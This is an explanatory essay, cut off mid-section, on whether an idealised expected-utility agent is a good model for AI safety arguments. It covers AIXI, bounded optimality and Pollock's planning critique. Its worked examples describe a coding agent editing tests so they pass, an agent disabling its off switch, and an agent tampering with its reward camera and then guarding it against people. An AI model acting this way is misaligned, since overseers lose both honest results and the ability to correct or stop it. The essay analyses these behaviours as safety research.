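# Is an idealised agent that predicts outcomes and picks the best action a useful model for AI safety?

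## The idealised agent and what safety arguments take from it

In AI safety research, the idealised agent is a simplified model of a decision-maker that predicts the outcome of every action open to it, scores each outcome and takes the action with the highest expected score. Economists have used this model of rational choice since the 1940s, and AI researchers adopted it from them. Many of the best-known arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous are based on how such an agent would behave. Critics with an engineering background object that nobody builds AI systems this way, because a real system faces far more actions than it could list or evaluate. Defenders answer that the model still shows the behaviour that capable systems tend towards, whatever their design.

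The idea is much older than computers. Stuart Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* traces it from Aristotle to Antoine Arnauld, who proposed in 1662 that people should act to maximise the expected value of the outcome. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli changed what "value" meant in response to a puzzle, which Naudé (2023) retells in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*. A casino tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays 2ⁿ dollars if that takes n tosses. The player has a half chance of 2 dollars, a quarter chance of 4, an eighth of 8, and so on. Each possibility adds one dollar to the average payout, so the average is infinite, yet nobody would pay much to play. Bernoulli proposed that people maximise the average of what the money is worth to them, and he called this worth utility. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out axioms for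 the theory.

Russell calls the version that AI researchers adopted the "standard model" of their field, in which people define the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of AI safety, describes an era when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom were prominent and safety researchers also came to treat AI systems as rational agents that maximise expected value. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) calls this the standard assumption about rationality in the machine learning and safety literatures, and a substantive one.

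### The formula and its four parts

Write A for the action space, the set of all actions, or sequences of actions, open to the agent at a given moment. Write P(o | a) for the probability that outcome o follows if the agent takes action a. U is the utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

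EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × U(o)

The idealised agent takes whichever action in A has the largest EU(a).

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to make a failing set of software tests pass. The agent can fix the program, or it can edit the tests so that they pass despite the fault. The engineers want the fault fixed, but their utility function depends only on the test results, assigning 10 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The following calculation uses invented probabilities.

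| Action | Fault gone, tests pass (U = 10) | Fault remains, tests pass (U = 10) | Tests fail (U = 0) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the program | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 6 + 1 + 0 = 7 |
| Edit the tests | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 + 9.5 + 0 = 9.5 |

The agent edits the tests. If the engineers had given the middle outcome a utility of 2, repairing would have an expected utility of 6.2 and editing 1.9, so the agent would repair the program. The scale is arbitrary because doubling every utility, or adding five to each, never changes which action the agent picks.

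Most tasks take more than one step. Tarsney represents such a task as a tree, with forks where the agent chooses, forks where chance determines what happens, and final outcomes at the tips. A strategy specifies the agent's choice at every fork where it has one. Each strategy gives one set of probabilities over the final outcomes, so the formula still applies, with *a* now standing for a whole strategy. But the action space grows very quickly with the number of steps, and ten options at each of twenty steps make 10²⁰ sequences.

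The one line of algebra contains four separate jobs:

1. Producing candidate actions. The formula takes the set A as given. In the example A had two members, and a third possibility, asking the engineers what they meant, never got a score because it was not on the list.
2. Predicting their outcomes, which is the P(o | a) term. A system that does this needs a world model, an internal representation from which it can predict the effects of actions.
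3. Scoring the outcomes, which is U(o).
4. Taking the top score. An agent could instead settle for any action that scores well enough, or pick at random among the better ones. The idealised agent always takes the maximum.

Informal accounts tend to skip the first job, which is coming up with plans. In *MIRI's Approach*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, sketches what a program must do to act productively in a complex environment: build a model of the world, predict what would happen under "various different plans", rank the predicted futures and carry out a plan that leads to a highly rated one. The sketch has no step for generating the plans. MIRI presents it as wildly simplified, so the omission is understandable, but the engineers' objection is about this missing step.

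### What safety researchers conclude from it

Safety researchers draw three main conclusions from the ideal. First, the agent exploits a badly specified goal, as the coding agent did with the tests. Russell thinks there is very little chance that people can specify their objectives completely and correctly in the real world. His example is software that selects social media content to maximise clicks, and learns to change its users so that their clicking becomes more predictable. Second, the agent gathers resources, because money or computing power raises the probability of a high-scoring outcome under almost any utility function. Third, it resists being switched off. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the operators halt the coding agent before it has edited the tests, which would leave them failing. Its expected utility drops from 9.5 to 8.55. If disabling the off switch had no other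 effect on its utility, the agent would gain 0.95 by doing so, even though its utility function places no value on survival. The general claim that very different goals give reasons for the same intermediate steps is called instrumental convergence.

These conclusions depend on which of the four parts one holds fixed. Russell argues that the mistake is in the scoring. He proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from human behaviour, and he cites a result that letting people switch such a machine off never lowers its expected utility. The machine is still a maximiser, but it does not treat its utility function as settled.

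### How developers make a current system

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of layers of simple units, joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Programmers show the network examples, measure its errors, and use an algorithm to adjust the weights a little at a time so that the errors shrink. They do not write the rules by which the network turns inputs into outputs.

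The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than a hundred independent experts helped to write, describes pretraining as the stage in which developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network over weeks or months. For a language model, these are mostly text, and the task is to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. The training procedure scores each prediction by the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The result is a base model, which continues text. Theorists of the idealised agent acknowledge how far this is from their starting point. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI, a mathematical definition of an optimal agent, to a wider class of utility functions. Part of its stated motivation is that next-token prediction has become the primary way of training frontier systems,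 though reinforcement learning still plays an important role.

Reinforcement learning is part of the next stage, post-training. Each output the model produces receives a reward, a number that the training procedure uses to strengthen or weaken the behaviour that produced it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward is based on people's preferences between answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the output, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running the model's code. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when the model is run. Much of that extra computing power goes to generating chains of thought, the intermediate steps that a "reasoning" model writes out before its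 final answer.

Of all these methods reinforcement learning looks most like the formula. In the textbook version that Russell gives, the learner has a reward function and a discount factor γ, a number that makes later rewards count for less, and it learns a policy that maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ at the second, and so on. A policy is the rule, in practice usually a neural network, that turns what a system observes into what it does. The maximising therefore ranges over policies, and it happens during training, through a great many small changes to the weights. None of those changes guarantees that training reaches the best policy there is. Afterwards the policy simply runs. Text goes in, probabilities for the next token come out, the surrounding software draws one token, and the process repeats. Nobody has programmed a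 step that lists the alternatives, forecasts their consequences and compares the scores. Training may have produced something inside the network that does part of this work, but only evidence about actual networks can settle that.

A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop in which it can call tools, see the results and continue. As Tarsney describes it, a user gives an objective in ordinary language, the model develops a plan, and the system carries the plan out automatically and revises it as feedback comes in. The software around the model, called scaffolding, typically supplies a memory, a web browser and control of a computer. Such an agent can go through something close to the four parts in plain text. For example, it may write down three plans, comment on how each would turn out, and pick one. Its candidates are then the three plans that the model happened to write.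 *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, an article in the magazine *Reason*, relies heavily on the distinction between the prediction engine, which training produces, and the agent framework around it, which people design.

### Three claims about AI systems and the ideal

People who argue over the idealised agent often run three claims together.

The first claim is that AI systems contain parts that list actions, predict their outcomes, score those outcomes and pick the action with the best score, whether a programmer put those parts there or training produced them. Checking this requires looking at the design or inside the network.

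The second claim is that AI systems behave as if they were built like this. Whatever goes on inside them, their choices fit the formula for some set of probabilities and some utility function. According to a summary from the Global Priorities Institute, a research group in philosophy and economics, such a system needs no explicit utility or probability function, because the theory is only used to understand and predict its decisions. The relevant evidence is whether the system's recorded choices are consistent with each other. But the claim is empty unless the allowed utility functions are limited in some way. Otherwise an observer can credit any system with a function that gives 1 to whatever it did and 0 to everything else, and no behaviour could count against the claim.

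The third claim is that as systems become more capable, their behaviour gets closer to the ideal agent's, though it may never match it. To support this, one would have to compare weaker systems with stronger ones, or find something in training or competition that pushes systems in this direction.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees as if it were maximising something, but it makes no predictions. A program can have all four parts and still choose badly because the good actions are missing from its list of candidates. The tendency could be real even if every system in use today falls well short of the ideal in both design and behaviour.

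*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides the work of intelligence into predicting the world and steering it towards some outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that real AIs have cleanly separated modules for the two, and they grant that no finite mind is perfectly efficient. They argue that any mind that does a difficult task very effectively must be doing both kinds of work in some sense, if only implicitly. They therefore reject the first claim and hold something close to the third, so failing to find a utility function inside a language model would not contradict their position.

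The engineering objection directly challenges the first claim, because the number of actions a system could list and the time it would take to evaluate them are facts about how it is built. The objection challenges the other two claims only if no feasible procedure would even approximate the choices that the full calculation would give.

Critics have argued since at least 2012, when the point came up in an online dispute, that finding a good action among astronomically many is the hard part of acting intelligently, and that the formula treats it as already solved. What a real system does depends on how it generates candidate actions and which shortcuts it takes, so a prediction that ignores these may describe a machine that nobody will build. Naudé adds that expected-utility methods restrict AI to narrow applications, or "small worlds", where he thinks worries about alignment (getting AI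 systems to do what people want) may be somewhat less urgent.

Defenders reply that they never meant the ideal as a design to build. MIRI points out that the designers of the chess computer Deep Blue relied on the theory of game trees, although the machine did not compute the full tree. On this view, shortcuts are ways of reaching high-scoring outcomes with less computation, and a more capable system is one whose shortcuts get closer to the ideal agent's results. An agent also hardly needs an exhaustive search to discover that more money would help, or that it will not finish the job if someone turns it off.

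## Why analyse an agent that could never run

Unbounded analysis means studying a program that would need an impossibly large amount of computing power to run. Defenders of the idealised agent usually explain why this is worth doing by telling the history of computer chess, starting well before computers existed.

In the 1830s the Mechanical Turk, a cabinet of gears that appeared to play chess, toured the United States. Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued in an 1836 essay that it was a hoax with a person inside, but he also argued that no machine could play chess at all. Each step in Charles Babbage's calculating machine necessarily follows from the one before, whereas Poe wrote that "no one move in chess necessarily follows upon any one other". He had noticed the real difficulty, which is how many ways a game can continue, but he wrongly concluded that it made chess impossible for a machine.

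In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described a procedure that plays perfect chess. It lists every legal move from the current position, every reply to each of those, and so on until every line of play has ended. It marks each final position as a win, a draw or a loss for White, then works backwards. A position gets the best mark among the positions that can follow it if White is to move, and the worst if Black is. White then plays the move that leads to the best mark. The procedure would eventually stop, because a rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move keeps the number of possible games finite. But Shannon put that number at around 10¹²⁰, which is too many for any computer to work through. He then described how a real machine might play, by looking a few moves ahead and counting pieces to judge the resulting positions. It took 47 years, and several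 new ideas about which lines of play a program can skip, before the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that someone who could not solve a problem even with unlimited computing power does not yet understand it. Poe lacked the idea of a search tree, and without it he could not have started on a chess program for any computer, however powerful. Soares, writing for MIRI in 2015, divides open problems in AI into those that researchers could solve by brute force on a big enough computer and those that they could not solve even then. Most of the field, including deep learning, works on the first kind, and MIRI chose the second. Soares also points to probability theory, which helps engineers even though nobody builds a perfect probabilistic reasoner. Engineers who know the theory can see in advance that if a learner gives a possibility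 zero probability, it will never learn that the possibility is true.

Chess is a somewhat favourable example for the method, because its rules supply the list of moves, the effect of each move and the final score. Once Shannon had the search tree, the only remaining problem was the amount of computation it required. An agent acting in the world has no such rules to supply these three things.

### AIXI, step by step

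AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is the nearest thing to Shannon's procedure for the world at large. At each step AIXI takes an action *a* and receives a percept *e*, made up of an observation and a reward *r*. The history *h* is the record of all actions and percepts so far.

1. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the world. Given the agent's actions, such a program outputs the observations and rewards that the agent would receive.
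2. It gives each program *q* a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler explanations count for more.
3. It discards every program whose output conflicts with the history, and adds up the weights of the rest:

W(h) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over all programs q that reproduce h

4. It predicts the next percept by asking how much of the surviving weight belongs to programs that output it. Here *hae* is the history with one more action and percept added:

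P(e | h, a) = W(hae) / W(h)

5. It picks the action with the highest expected total of future rewards, on the assumption that it will go on updating and maximising in the same way until a fixed last step:

V(h) = maxₐ Σₑ P(e | h, a) × (r + V(hae))

V is zero after the last step. Hutter writes all of this as a single equation, which is the expected-utility formula with every part specified. The probabilities come from the weighted programs, the utility is the sum of the rewards, and the agent evaluates every sequence of actions, so it doesn't need to generate candidates.

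Yudkowsky (2015) calls AIXI the "perfect rolling sphere" of the theory of advanced agents, unrealistic but necessary for understanding messier cases. He writes that, to a first approximation, it could solve any ordinary problem that a human being or an intergalactic civilisation could. AIXI is further from reality than Shannon's procedure, because no computer of any size could run it exactly. Some programs run forever without producing an output, and no general method identifies all of them. A variant called AIXItl considers only programs up to a length *l* that finish within a time *t*. Limiting the length to 1,000 bits, the length of 125 characters of plain text, still leaves about 10³⁰¹ programs to check.

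### Why such an agent would seize its reward channel

Hutter saw early on that the reward was a weak point. In a passage from his 2005 book, cited in Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he discussed the possibility that AIXI, or any advanced AI rewarded by people, might manipulate or threaten those people to increase its rewards. In 2001, Hibbard had proposed an AI that would recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language and use it as the reward. He came to accept that this design had the same problem, because the AI might alter people so that they expressed more happiness.

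Michael Cohen, who wrote a 2022 paper on the subject with Hutter and Michael Osborne, explains the argument in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Suppose people have a magic box that always correctly displays, as a number between 0 and 1, how good the world is compared with how good it could be. They want an AI to raise the number, so they point a camera at the box, and software reads the digits and passes them to the AI as its reward.

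The agent now has two explanations of its rewards. The reward follows either the number on the box or the number the camera records. If nothing has ever come between the camera and the box, both explanations fit the whole history. Suppose the box explanation takes a 12-bit program, the camera explanation takes a 13-bit program, and there are no other programs to consider. The box explanation then gets twice the weight of the camera explanation, so the agent gives them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3.

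The numbers in this example are invented. Useful work earns a reward of 0.6 a step, and 100 steps remain. The agent could also hold a card with a "1" on it in front of the camera. If the box explanation is right, this earns nothing for that step. If the camera explanation is right, it earns 1 at that step and at every later step.

| Plan | Total if reward follows the box | Total if reward follows the camera | Expected total |
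|---|---|---|---|
| Work throughout | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Try the card once, then do whichever pays more | 59.4 | 100 | 72.9 |

So the agent tries the card. The camera explanation is correct, since the number reaches the agent only through the camera. From then on, the agent has no reason to do useful work. Each step earns the maximum, and the agent can improve only the chance that the card stays in place. The obvious threat is the people who would take it down. For this reason, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, describe reinforcement learning as giving an agent an incentive to gain arbitrary power, including power over people.

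The same arithmetic shows which assumptions the argument depends on. The agent has to think of both the camera explanation and the card. It must also give the camera explanation a high enough probability, but this needs to be only above about 1.5 per cent with 100 steps left, or about 0.015 per cent with 10,000 steps left. It has to plan ahead, because an agent that looked only at the next reward would need a probability above 60 per cent before it tried the card. Cohen counts such short-sighted agents among the possible remedies. The argument also assumes that nobody can stop the agent. The podcast's host calls this a fairly precise argument with clear assumptions, and warns listeners that it is one specific story about how AI could go wrong, not the whole alignment problem.

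In AIXI's equation, a better understanding of people improves the predictions, P(e | h, a), but does not change the quantity that the agent maximises. AIXI could know that the card defeats the purpose of the box and still have the same goal. This is why a common reply to worries about machines with bad goals fails for AIXI. Both the worries and the reply are older than AIXI, and the reply was that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to understand what its makers meant.

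When the podcast's hosts asked why people could not simply tell the agent to make the world better, Cohen asked where that sentence would go in the program that selects the actions. AIXI could receive it only as another observation. The point is weaker for a language-model agent, which has been trained to treat sentences as instructions and usually acts on them.

An exact definition also lets researchers change one part of the agent and prove what follows, which was hardly possible when the dangerous machine was described only in words. Cohen and colleagues define an agent that learns to collect reward at least as well as a human mentor, and relies on the mentor less and less often. Under a formal assumption, which they also test with experiments, its world model eventually reflects that nothing it does to the outside world affects its reward, so it has no incentive to interfere with that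 world. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) approaches the same problem with causal influence diagrams, which show what an agent can affect and what its reward depends on.

### The diamond-maker

AIXI only maximises a number it receives from outside. In the MIRI post, Soares asks how one would write a program that pursues a goal in the world instead. His example is an imaginary computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to robotic factories and laboratories. Its goal is very simple, to make the universe contain as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms.

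Some tasks would be easy on such a computer. Suppose an indestructible box displays a picture and questions about it, then scores the answers. A bounded version of AIXI would become very good at answering, because it could test hypotheses about the box and give the answers that would score well according to the hypotheses that fit its observations. The box has to be indestructible because otherwise the best-scoring plan would probably be to open it and set the score to the maximum.

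The diamond task is harder because the environment doesn't supply a score. The program would have to rank the futures it predicts by how much diamond they contain. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that output percepts, and AIXI doesn't look inside them for carbon atoms. A programmer would need a kind of world model in which the program could find the carbon, and keep finding it after learning that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, when "carbon atom" might no longer be a basic item in the model. Soares says that nobody knew how to do this even by brute force.

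Trying to write the idealised agent as a program, even for an imaginary computer, is useful because it shows that U(o) is harder to specify than it looks in the formula, where it seems to be a table of numbers that someone fills in. A utility function over states of the world requires a way of reading those states. AIXI avoids this requirement by maximising a reward, so it specifies the agent in the formula only for one kind of utility, the sum of the rewards received.

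### What can go wrong with the method

Defenders of this approach are fairly open about its weaknesses. Results about an unrealistic agent may not carry over to realistic ones, and because nobody can run the code, mistakes that would quickly show up in a test can go unnoticed for years.

A subtler failure is to assume away the problem being studied. For example, an agent might have to decide whether to build a more capable successor. With unlimited computing power, it could simulate the successor exactly and watch what it does before deciding. But an agent can simulate another exactly only if it is the larger of the two, so this doesn't explain how to trust a successor more capable than oneself. Theorists who notice this have to restore the difficulty as an explicit requirement and start again.

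AIXI has a gap of this sort. Its definition separates the agent from the environment by a barrier that only actions and percepts cross. The camera and the card are in the environment, so AIXI can reason about them. Its own hardware is not, so AIXI has no proper way to represent the possibility that it might drop an anvil on its own head. A theorist could add a term to the equation for "all effects of the agent's actions on the agent", but this would only name the problem unless someone could say how to compute the term. The reward-channel argument doesn't need such a term, but claims about how AIXI would treat its own off switch are less well supported.

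### The critics' reply

Jacob Cannell, the most persistent critic in the comments under the MIRI post, raised the more basic objection that intelligence always involves using limited computing power efficiently. He compared it to computer graphics, where the underlying principles are simple but a working system consists of many special-purpose approximations, which engineers judge by trying them out. He thought that assuming unlimited computing power might even make a problem harder to think about, because the agent then has to score vastly more complex futures.

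Soares answered that anyone with too much computing power can leave some of it unused. Kaj Sotala replied that the assumption misdirects researchers' attention. He argued that they ask what happens to "carbon" when the one true model changes because they picture an agent that has one true model. A system with limited resources would keep several models at different levels of detail and switch between them as the task required. Its designers would still have to make sure that "carbon" in one model matched the right things in another, but Sotala expected anyone building a general AI to have to solve that anyway, probably by experiment. If he is right, the diamond-maker problem is partly a product of the idealisation.

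Soares disagreed that a field without exact solutions must rely on many special cases. He argued that the builders of expert systems in the 1970s could have said the same about their hand-written rules, before Judea Pearl and others worked out how to represent uncertain causes and effects mathematically and made a whole class of those rules obsolete. Cannell disputed this history. As he remembered it, the new methods took over only in a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and expert systems dominated elsewhere until neural networks began to replace them.

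Soares imagined asking a programmer from the future how an AI builds its model of the world. He strongly expected the programmer to explain the algorithm. Cannell expected the programmer to describe brain-like networks and to know in some detail what their circuits were doing. Soares also mentioned an answer that neither of them expected, that the programmer has no idea either and just trained a big neural network for a long time. That answer is by far the closest to the situation in 2026.

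The critics' side better predicted how capable AI would come about. Developers didn't first need to work out a theory of world models to build systems that hold conversations and answer questions about pictures. But Soares's post was about safety, and it opened by arguing that it is dangerous to build powerful systems without understanding why they work. The success of methods that their users don't understand does little to answer that argument.

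Cannell's alternative was to test AI systems in simulated worlds while they are still weak, and to keep the safest designs as they become more capable. Another commenter, Manfred, objected that more capable systems also have more actions available to them. A stamp-collecting system that can only buy stamps during the test might later be able to steal the money or acquire a printing press, and many different sets of preferences would have led to the same purchases during the test. Cannell thought that rich enough simulations would cover the extra actions. That seems plausible for a self-driving car, but much less so for a system meant to do original science.

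### An ideal with the limit built in

Critics of unlimited computing can still have an ideal of their own. The economist Herbert Simon argued from the 1950s that people and organisations cannot compare all their options, and that they typically search until they find one that is good enough. He called this satisficing, and the wider idea bounded rationality. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian gave a version of it a precise form in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They ask for the best program that a given machine can run, where AIXI and the chess tree ask for the best action:

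p* = the program p in L(M) with the highest V(p, M, E)

M is the machine, L(M) is the set of programs it can run, E is the range of environments it will face, and V is the average utility when M runs a program p in E. The time a program spends computing counts against it, because the environment keeps changing in the meantime.

Suppose a computer has one second to send out a delivery van. A program that compares every route would find one worth 10, but it needs an hour, and by then the delivery is worth nothing. A rule that sends the nearest van by the usual road scores 7. A program that compares ten likely routes finishes in time and scores 8, so it is the bounded-optimal program on this machine. On a machine 3,600 times faster, the exhaustive program would score highest. The best program therefore depends on the hardware, and it may be one that never calculates an expected utility.

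This ideal is closer to how developers make current systems. Training searches over the programs that a network of fixed size can implement and rewards those that work. In any realistic case, though, nobody can compute p*, the best of these programs, to check how close training has come. Russell and Subramanian have only moved the impossible calculation from the agent to its designer.

Bounded optimality doesn't remove the reward problem either. If the utility in V is the total reward, a program in L(M) that tries putting the card in front of the camera will beat its rivals whenever this collects more reward. The limit rules out only the tampering that the machine lacks the resources to find or carry out. One commenter saw a more hopeful use for a theory with limits, which is to prove how a design's behaviour changes as it gains speed and memory, for example that it grows more cautious until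 people have trained it further. Nothing of this kind can be proved about an agent with infinite resources, because it has no speed or memory left to gain.

### When an idealisation is safe to use

Physicists often use false assumptions, and whether one is acceptable depends on what they want to conclude. If they ignore air resistance, they predict that a steel ball and a feather dropped from the same height will land together. The predicted time is nearly right for the ball but far too short for the feather.

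The same test works for the idealised agent. An idealisation is safe to use for a given conclusion if the conclusion still holds when we relax the false assumption until it fits the real systems. Showing that the conclusion holds after cutting 10³⁰¹ programs to 10³⁰⁰ would prove nothing about a machine that considers five. A conclusion that fails the test may still be true of real systems, but the argument for it then has to be based on how those systems work.

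Yudkowsky's claim that AIXI could solve any ordinary problem fails for any agent that could actually run, because it depends entirely on unlimited computing power. The reward-channel argument holds up much better, because the calculation with the card used only two hypotheses and two plans, and anyone could do it on paper. The argument does require an agent that has thought of the card and chooses its actions to get future reward. Whether systems trained with rewards are such agents is a separate question, which more computing power does not answer.

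A physical experiment with very modest computing supports a broader conclusion, that a search will find routes its designers did not foresee. In 2002, as Soares recounts in the MIRI post, Bird and Layzell used a simple evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. Human designers build oscillators with capacitors. One of the search's solutions instead used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. A test on a simulated board would not have revealed this unless someone had thought to simulate the radio waves. The search had no world model and made no plans, so the experiment is not evidence that such a system would go on to protect its solution from the people in the laboratory.

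## Choosing among more actions than can be listed

The engineering objection starts from the size of the action space. If a system can examine only a tiny fraction of the possible actions, much of its success depends on how it selects them.

Chess, Shannon's example, is a small case. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, a game of 80 turns, counting both players, can go in about 35⁸⁰ ways, or 3 × 10¹²³. If a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it can produce 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, different answers of 1,000 tokens. A computer that had scored a billion billion answers every second since the Big Bang would have scored about 4 × 10³⁵ by now. Nearly all the possible answers are gibberish, but even if only two tokens made sense at each position, about 10³⁰¹ answers would remain.

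An agent can sometimes find the best option without listing them all. On a street grid of 20 blocks by 20, a driver who only goes north or east can take about 138 billion routes from one corner to the opposite one. A route planner can find the quickest by visiting each of the 441 crossings once and recording the quickest way to get there, instead of comparing every complete route. This works because the time for a route is the sum of the times for its parts, and because the best way onward from a crossing doesn't depend on how the driver reached it. A business plan or a page of prose has neither property, since a paragraph that works after one opening may be useless after another.

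### Is skipping actions still maximising?

In the online dispute of 2012, a critic of the idealised agent argued that an agent in the real world has to pick from more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ actions, and does so with shortcuts. It may reason backwards from what it wants, predict only as accurately as time allows, or work out which of two options is better without giving either a number. To an observer, such an agent seems to prefer some actions to others, but the apparent preference may come entirely from the way it generates actions rather than from what it values.

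The critic's example was a pet owner who needs someone else to feed the animals. That person will need a key to get in, and a shop in town copies keys, so the owner goes to the shop. The owner decides this without listing the available actions and rejecting the bad ones.

A defender replied that searching backwards is a conventional way to explore a tree of possible futures. Every agent with limited resources has to skip some branches of the tree, and the defender argued that such an agent is still an expected-utility maximiser.

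The critic then described a choice between two actions, one worth 1,000 and one worth 100. By reasoning backward, the agent happens to find the action worth 100. It misses the better one because there are too many actions to search, so it takes the worse one. A defender could rescue the theory by declaring that being easy to reach is itself valuable and assigning the chosen action a utility of 2,000. The critic called this moving the goalposts. Saying instead that the agent got as much utility as its limitations allowed is nearly a tautology, because it would be true whatever the agent did.

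Who is right depends on the kind of pruning. Some chess programs use alpha-beta pruning, which skips only branches that cannot affect the result. Suppose a program playing White has found a move that keeps the game level and is now considering another. If the first reply it examines wins Black a rook for nothing, it can drop the move without examining Black's other replies. With 35 moves per position and a search eight turns deep, this method can cut the number of final positions examined from about 2.25 trillion to about 3 million, and it still returns a move exactly as good as the full search to that depth would. The defender's description fits such a program well. It fits much less well when a program skips branches because they look unpromising. That program may miss the action worth 1,000, so predicting its behaviour requires knowing which branches it skips.

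The critic, a programmer, also recalled a contest that shows how much the method of generating candidates can matter. Contestants had ten seconds of computing time to draw light reflecting inside ellipsoids. The organisers had made a reference picture by firing simulated photons in random directions for about ten hours. With random firing, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of photons, so cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many photons. The best contestants fired photons in regular patterns, and their error shrank in proportion to 1/n. By the critic's account, their pictures were more accurate than the reference, and the organisers' program would have needed months to match them.

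This story supports the critic's view that clever methods beat brute force, but it also supports the defender, because both programs were approaching the same picture. Someone who knew the laws of optics could have predicted what the best entries would look like without knowing how they fired their photons. The idealised agent is similarly useful for prediction when different shortcuts lead to the same action, as they might if one action is much better than the rest and fairly easy to find. It is a poor guide when different shortcuts lead to different actions.

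### Plans that can always be improved

In *Against Optimality*, the philosopher John Pollock makes the stronger claim that there is usually no best plan outside small artificial problems. He imagines an office robot that has to copy a document and deliver it to either of two offices. Office 1 is easier to reach, so delivering there has the higher expected value. But delivering to office 2 and then recharging its battery is better than only delivering to office 1. Delivering to office 1 and then recharging is better still, but adding another useful errand to the plan for office 2 makes that plan better again. Because this can continue indefinitely, a robot that may adopt a plan only when no competing plan has a higher expected value can never adopt one.

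Pollock uses a second example to argue that recharging the battery can't be left out of the comparison just because it is a separate matter. A one-ton truck has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver. Carrying both at once risks damaging the springs, but it is still better than carrying only the gold or only the silver. Making two trips would be best, but that plan joins two unrelated errands, so a rule against joining such errands would exclude it.

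The only plans that cannot be extended are what Pollock calls universal plans, which specify what the agent will do in every situation for the rest of its existence. He accepts that expected value can rank these plans. However, an agent that distinguished situations by only 300 yes-or-no properties would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) situations. Pollock thinks it preposterous that a real agent could work out such a plan, even if it grouped similar situations together.

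If the agent has a finite life and finitely many options, a best universal plan exists, and the difficulty is again finding it. Pollock's robot example shows that "the best plan" has no meaning until someone specifies what the plan has to cover, but it doesn't show that the ideal is incoherent once they have done so.

Pollock also gives a puzzle in which people easily choose from an enormous number of possible plans. A table holds 300 blocks, each with a button that sends a robot arm to remove it. Each push costs 2 dollars, and each block removed earns 100. Each block has a 50 per cent chance of being greasy. The arm always removes a dry block, but it removes a greasy one only 10 per cent of the time. The player has 300 turns and may pay a dollar between turns to see which blocks are left. Everyone Pollock asked quickly found the best plan, which is to push every button once and never look.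 A first push succeeds 55 per cent of the time, so it is worth 55 − 2 = 53 dollars on average. A block that remains after one push must be greasy, so a second push is worth only 10 − 2 = 8 dollars on average.

A universal plan for the same puzzle would have to cover more than 10⁷⁴⁴ states of knowledge. Pollock surveyed the planning programs of the time and found that none could solve the puzzle and most could not represent it. People solve it because they notice that the blocks are all alike, which makes almost all those states irrelevant.

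In place of the search for a best plan, Pollock proposes that an agent keep one master plan, made by merging all the plans it has adopted and not yet carried out, and go on improving it. The agent thinks of a change C to its master plan M and calculates

MEV(C, M) = EV(M with C) − EV(M)

where EV is expected value and MEV is the marginal expected value of the change. If the result is positive, the agent makes the change, and then it looks for another. Simon's satisficer stops searching once a plan passes some threshold. Pollock's agent acts on the best plan it has so far, but replaces it whenever it finds a better one.

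The rule begins with the agent thinking of a change, a step that the formula for the idealised agent leaves out. Pollock says that a complete theory must explain how the agent does this, and that random changes would rarely be any good. He tentatively suggests working backwards from goals, as the pet owner did.

Pollock's rule doesn't protect against a badly specified goal. Suppose the coding agent from the start of the report, whose utility depends only on whether the tests pass, followed this rule. Its master plan is to repair the program, which has an expected value of 7. Once it finds a plan to edit the tests instead, with an expected value of 9.5, switching has a marginal expected value of 2.5, so it switches. The agent only has to find one bad plan that scores higher than its current plan, not the best plan in the whole action space.

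### A loop over every possible action

A well-known exchange about AI risk shows how easily people overlook the search. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, discussed the subject by phone and email with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped to build Skype. The record was published as Karnofsky and Tallinn's *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (2011). Karnofsky thought that a very capable AI could work like Google Maps, giving advice and leaving the action to people, and he wrote a short program to show what he had in mind:

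1. Construct a utility function from what the user asks for.
2. Take the next action on a list of all possible actions, predict its outcome, and calculate the utility of that outcome.
3. If this is the highest utility so far, remember the action.
4. When the list is finished, report the remembered action to the user, with its predicted consequences.

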